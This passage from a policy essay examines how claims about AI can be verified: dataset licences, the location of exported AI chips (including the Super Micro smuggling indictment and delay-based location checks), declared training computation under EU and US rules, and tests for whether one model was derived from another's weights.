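All these methods start with a file that somebody has already collected and labelled, and they cannot prove that the label is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a weather report. A secure computer can prove that it fetched a report of rain in New York from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, a training certificate could prove that a developer used a file from a data broker's "licensed" collection in a particular update, but not that the broker had a licence.

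The false palm oil declaration worked the same way. Many licence labels on public datasets are also wrong, and recording them in a secure log would preserve the mistakes.

Licences can provide evidence outside the log. A publisher could sign a licence that includes the hash of each e-book it supplies, and an auditor could compare those hashes with the developer's records. The auditor would still have to confirm that the publisher owned the rights. This would work for a few hundred large suppliers but not for billions of web pages, because most of their owners have never signed a licence.

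A claim that a text is human-written is harder to verify. Developers pay people to write examples for their models, and a writer can paste in a chatbot's answer. The hash of a text is the same whoever wrote it, and a signature shows only that the signer claims to be the author. A supplier could keep drafts and a record of each edit, which take more effort to fake than a label, but it would have to collect them while the person was writing.

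## Can the location of AI chips be certified?

Chips have an advantage over ore, cooking oil and datasets because the first entry in a chip's record is usually true. A few companies, led by Nvidia, design the chips that American export rules restrict. They give each chip a serial number and have no reason to lie about which chip it is.

Advanced chips also contain a secret key, a long number that the chip can use but is not supposed to reveal. The key lets a distant computer identify the chip in a way that isn't possible with a tag on a bag of ore. The computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to calculate a signed reply, which the computer can verify without knowing the key. An old reply can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

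The claim itself is harder to certify, however, because a chip's location can change, unlike a diamond's country of origin. Even after inspectors confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, they have to keep checking, because it could be moved at any time.

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, counting each chip by its power relative to Nvidia's H100. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is a statistical estimate of undetected smuggling.

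Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records shipping there. Taiwan records a server's first destination, while China records where it was made, so the gap reflects servers that arrived through other countries. Many could be ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers. Some of these may have had export licences, and national totals cannot show which warehouse the others left from.

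### The Super Micro case

Super Micro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder and a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The indictment does not name Super Micro, but the company has acknowledged the connection.

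The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang told executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", to order servers as if for the company's own use. In the alleged scheme, Super Micro shipped the servers through Taiwan to Company-1, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents persuaded Super Micro's compliance staff that Company-1 was the real user.

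Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of these reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a total for the full period.

Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say Chang then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

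For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers that did not work. They reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department inspected in December. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing for that inspection by using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved to the replicas and their boxes.

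A serial number on a sticker is no more reliable than a tag on a bag of coltan. The secret key would have been much harder to fake, because a replica has no chip to produce a signed reply. An inspector could also have exposed these replicas without the key by trying to turn one on.

### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea does not prove the case against the other two men. Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the indictment. Taiwanese prosecutors also brought indictments in August over forged documents.

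| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Sun joined a conspiracy to get restricted servers to China | Admitted in his guilty plea |
| Liaw and Chang directed the orders through Company-1 | Alleged; Liaw denies the charges |
| At least $510 million worth of servers reached China in spring 2025 | Alleged |
| Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases | Alleged |
| Super Micro itself committed a crime | Not alleged; the company says the defendants deceived it |

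Super Micro has cut ties with all three men, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Conspiring to violate export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison, but the alleged scheme still ran for about two years.

### Six ways to check

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate six location checks that could be working within about a year. The ratings are their own judgements of how well each check would hold up against shell companies, smuggling brokers and state-backed buyers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers most of the same methods and assesses whether each one is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

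| Check | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed | Meets CSET's four criteria? | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Little | Not assessed | Forge them |
| On-site visit | High | Most | Yes | Show replicas |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Some, for installation | No | Feed in fake video |
| Video tour directed by the auditor | Medium | Some | No | Feed in fake video |
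| Random return request | High | Some | No | Send a relabelled chip |
| Response delay | High | Little | Yes | Steal the chip's key |

Documents are the weakest evidence because most come from the companies under suspicion. The chain of custody also becomes hard to follow after the first sale. Nvidia sells to some customers directly and reaches others through server makers or a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. The distributors are a convenient control point, but an auditor who stops there learns nothing about what the resellers did. American law does not hold Nvidia or a server maker responsible for a later resale unless the company knew that the buyer planned to divert the chips, but a seller is not allowed to ignore warning signs or deliberately avoid learning about them.

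On-site visits get a high rating, although the Super Micro defendants allegedly used a hair dryer to prepare for one. The rating seems fair only if inspectors do more than read stickers. Avellar and Grunewald say that inspectors should look for signs of tampering, make sure the equipment works and check the identity of the people showing them round. One Super Micro defendant had allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using serial numbers to choose which chips to examine, then confirming the identity of those chips with their keys.

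Video is cheaper, but software can now generate convincing footage of a data centre. An auditor can make faking harder by asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code. If there were also laser scanners around the equipment, a cheat would have to fool those too.

The two papers disagree most about random return requests. For each request, the Commerce Department would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Because the department chooses the chip, an owner could not pass the check by keeping a few real ones to show visitors. If the owner has sold half its chips to smugglers, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of five requests will be for a missing chip.

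Pulling a chip out of a server is not a great burden, since data centres already do it when chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. But a smuggler could put the requested serial number on a different chip, so embassy staff would need training. A smuggler could also retrieve one missing chip before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes a few hours, although doing this for every request would be expensive.

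CSET rejects these "mail-in inspections" as insufficiently secure. This seems justified if staff only compare serial numbers. If they also plug the chip in and test its key, a relabelled chip would fail, and the method would deserve a rating closer to the high one.

### How far away can the chip be?

The remaining method measures how quickly a chip replies. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed it as an alternative to satellite positioning. It is much less precise but harder to fake. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that people can fake satellite signals, and that the signals often do not get through the walls of a data centre.

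The method needs landmark servers, which are trusted computers in known places. A landmark sends a random number to the chip and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most half that time to travel each way, so the distance *d* between landmark and chip satisfies

*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

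A 10-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays and signing the reply takes time.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the signal can travel. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one could come from a distant chip or a poor connection. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near Singapore, but it cannot prove that a chip is in China.

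How fast the reply must be to rule out a country depends on the landmark's distance from it. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds comfortably rules out a chip in China, though the chip could still be in Jakarta. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to exclude China. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within the maximum distance that each reply time allows.

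Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, faster than signals in fibre, so a smuggler with a chain of radio masts could, in principle, answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away. A cautious regulator would use this larger distance near a border.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the chip software at under $1 million and that of running the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both figures come from the institute's earlier work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the assumptions behind the running costs: 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year.

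If the network checked a million chips, it would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year. Even the highest annual total, $12.5 million, is about 2.5 per cent of the value of the servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in those few weeks of 2025. But these estimates cover only software and servers. Someone would also have to keep a register of where each chip should be, answer owners' questions and investigate chips that do not reply.

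CSET is less optimistic and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would find and at what cost. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks in any scenario.

This result strongly supports delay checks, but inspections are still needed, because a missed reply gives investigators a lead that someone has to follow up by visiting the building. The result also does not show how much smuggling the checks would prevent. Feldgoise said that the extra cost to smugglers would deter some of it, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

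The Commerce Department could not afford to visit every site. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the department's export-control bureau for fiscal 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave it short of resources. They suggest running delay checks continuously, adding occasional video inspections, and saving on-site visits for risky exports and unexplained results.

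### What delay checks would miss

Delay checks work only after someone installs a chip and connects it to a network, so they would miss a diversion during shipping. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes, and the landmarks would have received no replies from them. The lack of replies would have been suspicious only if the rules had set a deadline for connecting new chips.

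American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some AI chip shipments that they considered high-risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025), which cites a Reuters investigation. The devices can help with a few suspicious shipments, but smugglers who unpack and repack every server have a good chance of finding them.

Chips also stop responding when they break down. At the failure rate in the study of 1,056 chips, about 4,500 in every million would do so each year. A smuggler could report a missing chip as broken, so the regulator would need to see the remains of at least some of the chips reported as broken.

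Theft of the key is a more serious problem, because the landmark measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If someone copies a chip's key to an ordinary computer in Singapore, that computer can answer promptly while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised individual chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. A regulator would also need to know whether a computer could imitate those peculiarities.

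Stealing thousands of keys would probably cost much more than buying a hair dryer. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements for many chips at once. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing landmarks densely near countries with a high risk of diversion and requiring owners to register each chip at a particular site.

A chip register can show that the registered chips are in place, but not that a company has no others. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, when they concentrated on facilities that the government had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. CSET wants one organisation to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because the record could otherwise be lost each time a chip changes owner.

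Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip, because a customer in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, the same month as the Super Micro indictment. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden country.

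The bill does not require delay checks. It would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced. The concern is reasonable, because a company that knows when the inspectors are coming can have the replicas ready. The department could require surprise inspections in its regulations, but the bill does not oblige it to.

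Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* criticizes the bill, arguing that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because companies install chips inside layers of other equipment that outsiders cannot easily see. Other critics say a year is too short, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied in Transformer that Nvidia's documents show its processors already contain the necessary key. By one estimate, the work could take as little as six months.

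Nvidia has since weakened the argument about feasibility. It is developing opt-in software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and the software will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the required tracking was technically doable. Tracking might still not stop a determined smuggler, and optional software certainly would not, because the smuggler would leave it switched off.

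After the Super Micro arrests, an Nvidia spokesperson defended the existing system, saying that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective" and that Nvidia does not service diverted machines (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). The lack of service must make smuggled chips less attractive, but hundreds of thousands have probably reached China anyway, so it is hard to call the system effective.

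Opponents also worry about surveillance and compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let the American government read private messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The comparison is also weak because a chip can prove its location without revealing what it is computing. Some security risk remains, since any new software that responds to outside messages could contain a flaw that hackers can exploit.

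In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures, including this one, to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. China condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Negotiations continued in November. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the final text (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support improves the bill's chances, but Congress had not yet settled the matter.

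If the bill passes, the Commerce Department will still have to act on what the checks find. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted its export-control bureau. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only on 23 November 2026, after the affair became public. The government already suspected the company, and knowing the chips' location more precisely might not have made it act sooner.

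## Can a declaration of computing power used in training be checked?

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not what it is used for. The same chip could be used to train a language model for a Chinese company in January and to recommend videos to shoppers in February. To learn who used the chip or how much training it did, regulators rely mostly on what developers and data centres tell them. They can at least test a declared amount of training computation for consistency, because there are two independent ways to calculate it.

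### Counting from the model and from the hardware

To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Total training computation *C* is therefore

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 10^25 FLOPs.

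The other method starts from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula a cloud provider would use:

*C* = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. In practice it may reach 40 per cent of that, because chips wait for data and for one another. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 30 days, they do about 10^25 operations. A bill for these chips would be consistent with a developer's declaration of the model above.

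Both formulas contain a number that outsiders often have to guess. One is *N*, which should count only the weights a model uses for each token, and many recent models use only some of theirs. Someone who knows that a model has a trillion weights, but not that it uses only 100 billion for each token, will overestimate the computing power used in training tenfold. The other is utilisation. If an auditor knows only that it was between 20 and 50 per cent, the 10,000 chips could have performed anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

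### The European thresholds

That range straddles the main computing threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10^25 FLOPs. A general-purpose model trained with more than this is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOPs, as a sign that a model is general-purpose and so needs a summary of its training data.

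Nobody independently checks the declared figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no technical means of confirming that reported computation was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

Even an honest developer has to decide which computation to include in a declaration. When the EU drafted the Act, the initial training on large amounts of text accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now use much more computing power for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data, and rules based on computation often leave these out. The Act's preamble, however, counts any activity before release that is meant to improve the model, including fine-tuning and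 the generation of synthetic data.

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually stays below the thresholds. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if its own training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, that means more than 10^25 FLOPs. If the company cannot find out how much computation the original used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

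The computing power used in distillation is harder to count. Suppose a large model uses 500 billion weights per token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. It generates a trillion tokens of answers, which a developer uses to train a model with 20 billion weights. Generating the answers takes only about two operations per weight per token, because the large model's weights do not change.

| What the developer counts | Computation for the smaller model |
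|---|---|
| Training on the answers | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Training, plus writing the answers | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Both, plus training the large model | 6 × 10^25 |

The preamble supports the figure in the middle row, which is about a ninth of the systemic-risk threshold, although the smaller model may have acquired much of the larger one's ability. A developer that bought the answers from another company may not know how big that company's model is, in which case it cannot calculate this figure either.

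Citing Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari describes two more ways around a threshold. A developer can add weights to a model after an initial training run that stayed under the limit. It can also let the finished model compute for longer before each answer, which improves the answers but does not count as training.

### How far outsiders can err

Most leading developers keep their training computation secret, so outsiders estimate it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train.

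According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the company has since said that this includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter there pointed out that "most" would still be accurate if the largest models had used more.

Anthropic's correction is also an attestation that outsiders cannot check. A low figure makes the company look efficient and could keep its models outside laws that start at 10^26 FLOPs, as California's does. Avoiding those laws seems an unlikely motive, however, because Anthropic has been asking since June for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10^25. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said this change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

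Other researchers have wanted to raise the European threshold instead. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move it from 10^25 to 10^26, because more and more models will cross the lower line. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Anthropic's figures are a good reason not to raise the threshold, since doing so would have exempted most of the company's 2026 models. The figures also make the forecast less certain, because projections of future training runs have to start from estimates of past ones.

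Supporters of international limits on AI worry about the same figures. backslashN argues that some proposed agreements assume dangerous models need very large groups of chips, which inspectors could find and monitor. If developers can build leading models with less computation, smaller groups of chips matter too, and there are many more of them.

### Computation mixes like fuel

Nothing in a computing operation shows whether it was part of training. The same chips can train a model at night and answer customers' questions by day, and a developer can record an early training run as research. An auditor who knows that a company has 10,000 chips can therefore estimate the most computing power it could have used for training, but not how much it actually used. The European Commission's capacity check on refineries has the same weakness.

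A developer can also split a training run among chips with different owners. If it rents equal capacity from five cloud companies for a run of 10^25 FLOPs, each company sees only 2 × 10^24. Splitting a run between distant sites used to be impractical because the chips must exchange so much information. Ansari reports that start-ups have now trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models have at most 10 billion weights and are far smaller than the leading ones.

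Software can sometimes recognise AI training from outside. In one set of tests, programs identified it with 95 per cent accuracy from power use, network traffic and how busy the chips were, but the operators were cooperating. Ansari found no systematic test in which operators disguised their work, and no published false-positive rate for spotting training from electricity use alone.

Computing time is easier to check than waste oil in one respect, because nobody can save unused time for later, or import more of it unnoticed if inspectors know where the chips are. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a bookkeeping system based on this. Each AI company would log every chip-hour with the type of work, the user, the model and the data, and an independent auditor would check the log. The company would then publish the share of chip-hours that went to each purpose.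 In their example, research to make models more capable accounts for 66 per cent.

This is mass balance applied to computation, and it has the familiar flaw that an employee can label research as customer service without changing the totals. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

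A 6 per cent margin of error is small enough to show whether a company has moved a large part of its computing away from research, which is the purpose of the measurement. It is too large to show whether the company has secretly crossed a training threshold. At the speed assumed above, a company with a million H100s does about 1.3 × 10^28 operations a year, and 6 per cent of that is enough for about 75 training runs of 10^25 operations each.

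Even perfect logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would leave most of the world's AI computing power unaccounted for. Together, the three companies used only 20 to 30 per cent of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### Which checks are ready?

In 2025 Reuel and colleagues still listed checking what chips are used for as an unsolved problem in AI governance. The two 2026 surveys rate individual checks by different criteria. Ansari considers whether the technology exists, while Avellar and Grunewald consider whether anyone already uses the check and how well it would work against determined evaders.

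| Check | Readiness (Ansari) | Maturity and effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Established; medium | Shell company |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Not rated | Relatively established; low | Front company in a suitable trade |
| Audits of capacity sold | Deployable now, for the billing records | Novel; medium | Several cloud providers |
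| Chip registry | Near-term | Not rated | Chips missing from the registry |
| Usage records signed by the chip | Needs research and development | Not rated | Tampering, or older chips |

A chip seller or cloud company can verify who its customers are, much as banks have long had to. It collects the customer's registration number, owners, directors, addresses and intended use, then screens the names against government blacklists. Avellar and Grunewald call these checks established because exporters already make simple ones. Ansari is more cautious because he is considering cloud customers, who can go to another provider if one refuses them. Because the checks take place before the sale, they cannot reveal what the customer does later.

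Comparing the declared use with the customer's business takes little effort. A small biology laboratory that orders as much computing as a large AI company should be called and asked why. But a competent smuggler will set up a company whose business explains the order, and support its story with documents like the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case.

Audits of capacity sold are more promising because the cloud provider and the customer both have reason to record the amount. The provider wants full payment, and the customer doesn't want to pay for time it didn't get. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, the provider would take each customer's logs, calculate the operations with the hardware formula, compare the total with the hours billed, and report twice a year. The records exist, as Ansari says, but using them to audit customers would be new. Providers would also have to share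 figures, as banks do to detect fraud, because a customer could otherwise divide its training among them and stay under the limit at each. These audits wouldn't cover a developer that trains in its own data centre, because there would be no bill to check against.

A chip registry would give the auditor an upper limit on the total computing power. Each chip would get an entry at the factory, and its owners would update the entry with every sale until the chip was destroyed. Factories are an excellent place to register chips because fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, according to Ansari. The registry's weakness is chips that have already been smuggled, because their current owners have no reason to register them.

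### Meters inside the chip

The most ambitious proposal is to have the chip count its own operations and sign the result. H100s already contain operation counters, but the manufacturer designed them for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its software. Ansari considers these counters the cheapest option and the least secure against cheating.

Two stronger designs exist only as proposals. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each of which deducts from an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but an attacker could reach them individually. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. This second design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

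According to estimates cited by Ansari, developing the meters would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough data centres to have the new chips. If manufacturers started now, the meters would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

Even a trustworthy meter would measure only how much computing a chip did. To total the computing used in a training run, an auditor would also need to know which chips worked on it and when, and a developer could leave some out. A log of training steps that the auditor can replay would help to connect the meter readings to the run, because each step takes a predictable number of operations.

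### The American rule on remote use

The US Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American export law therefore barely applied to rented computing for years.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

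The rule limits computing capacity, not the number of operations in a training run. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed above, these would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOPs.

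Capacity is a sensible choice because an operator knows how many chips it has rented out, while only the customer knows which jobs belong to one training run. The operator is much better placed than the insurers who collected price attestations for Russian oil, who rarely saw a price. It also has more to lose than they did, because a data centre that breaks the rule risks losing its supply of new chips. A middleman that rents capacity and resells it has less to lose, and the operator may never learn who the middleman's customers are.

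The limit applies to each data centre, or to several linked to work as one. A Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators and link the chips itself. Regulators might well treat the five sites as linked, but each operator could truthfully say it had stayed below the limit.

A chip's user, like its location, can change after the sale, so the rule also requires a licence if a data centre later begins serving such customers. Data centres that were already serving them before the rule's publication have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", so the rule has no enforcement record yet. The Commerce Department now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely smuggling routes, but it exempts American-owned companies there if the exporter reports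 the sales.

For most customers, the operator has to establish only where the parent company has its headquarters, which is easier to check than what the chips computed. But the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that suggest products and videos, depends on how the customer uses the chips. The department reasonably says that these systems don't pose the same threat, but a company can use chips it rented for recommendations to train a language model. To catch this, the operator would have to monitor its customer's work, and the available methods have been tested mainly on customers who weren't hiding anything.

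## Can the source of a fine-tuned or distilled model be established?

A company that rents chips to train a model often starts from one that somebody else trained. It can take that model's weights and change them by fine-tuning, compressing them, or averaging them with another model's weights, which developers call merging. It can also distil the model without copying any weights.

Many models have both kinds of parent. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on answers from its own larger model, R1. A rights holder or a safety regulator might care about either parent, but a test that identifies one usually misses the other. A hash of the model's weights can't identify either, because any further training changes the hash.

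### Comparing weights

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models share weights without running either of them. A language model passes a list of *d* numbers through a stack of blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to the list. In the part of the block that matters here, one table of weights, *W*ᵢₙ, expands the list, and another, *W*ₒᵤₜ, shrinks the result back to *d* numbers. The test has six steps:

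1. For each block, multiply the two tables to get a square table, *M* = *W*ₒᵤₜ*W*ᵢₙ.
2. Calculate *R* = *M* − (tr(*M*)/*d*)*I*, which subtracts the average of *M*'s diagonal from every entry on that diagonal. Training gives most models a pronounced diagonal, so this removes a resemblance that unrelated models share.
3. Write *R* as one long list of numbers and scale it to length 1. This list is the block's signature.
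4. Pair the blocks of one model with those of the other so that their signatures match as closely as possible.
5. Average the similarity of the paired signatures. A score near 1 suggests shared weights, and a score near 0 suggests none.
6. Score the first model against several models known to be independent of it, and call the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them.

Someone hiding a copy could shuffle the internal units of each block, which rearranges both tables without changing the model's answers. The two rearrangements cancel out in the product *M*, so the score stays the same. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the units in public models from four families, a simpler test that compares weights directly lost more than 93 per cent of its signal.

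They tried their method on 52 pairs of very small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each. It separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in both sets. Among the language models, the lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, for a copy that had lost 70 per cent of its weights, and the highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Models distilled from scratch averaged 0.002, about the same as independent models. The test correctly classes them as unrelated because they inherited no weights, so a low score cannot rule out distillation.

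Thakur and Khoury also compared Meta's LLaMA-2-7B with ten public models. Two documented descendants, Meta's chat version and Vicuna, scored 0.995 and 0.996. A third, CodeLlama, scored 0.336 because it was trained much more after being copied. None of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004.

A gap that wide is convincing, but seven models are too few to establish a low error rate. With seven independent scores for comparison, the lowest false-positive probability the method can formally support is one in eight. The test also needs the weights of both models, and the models must have the same number of blocks and the same *d*. The score is the same in both directions, so investigators need release dates or other records to tell the parent from the child.

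Deliberately disguising a model's source may also do little harm to its performance. In an experiment on small networks, an attacker adjusted the weights to reduce the similarity score to that of an unrelated model, which increased the network's error by only 1.5 per cent.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In the summer of 2025, Huawei published the weights of its Pangu Pro MoE model. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group had measured how widely certain weights vary within each layer of the two models, and reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of measurements.

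Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied that it had made the model by further training another company's model. It said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Pangu's developers also objected that HonestAGI's method gave high correlations for other pairs of models.

That objection is serious, because a profile with only a few numbers per layer could match between two models simply because their developers trained them in similar ways. Thakur and Khoury found that a score based only on the diagonal, which training also produces in unrelated models, did worse than guessing. Their full test would need adapting before it could settle the dispute, because Pangu divides part of each block among many specialised sub-networks and Qwen 2.5-14B does not. Neither HonestAGI's correlation nor Huawei's denial establishes whether copying took place. A reliable record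 of Pangu's training from the first update would be much better evidence than either.

### Asking both models the same questions

Many companies keep their weights secret, so an outsider can only send their models questions and read the answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) borrows an idea from manuscript scholars, who infer that two copies with the same unusual mistakes probably have a common ancestor.

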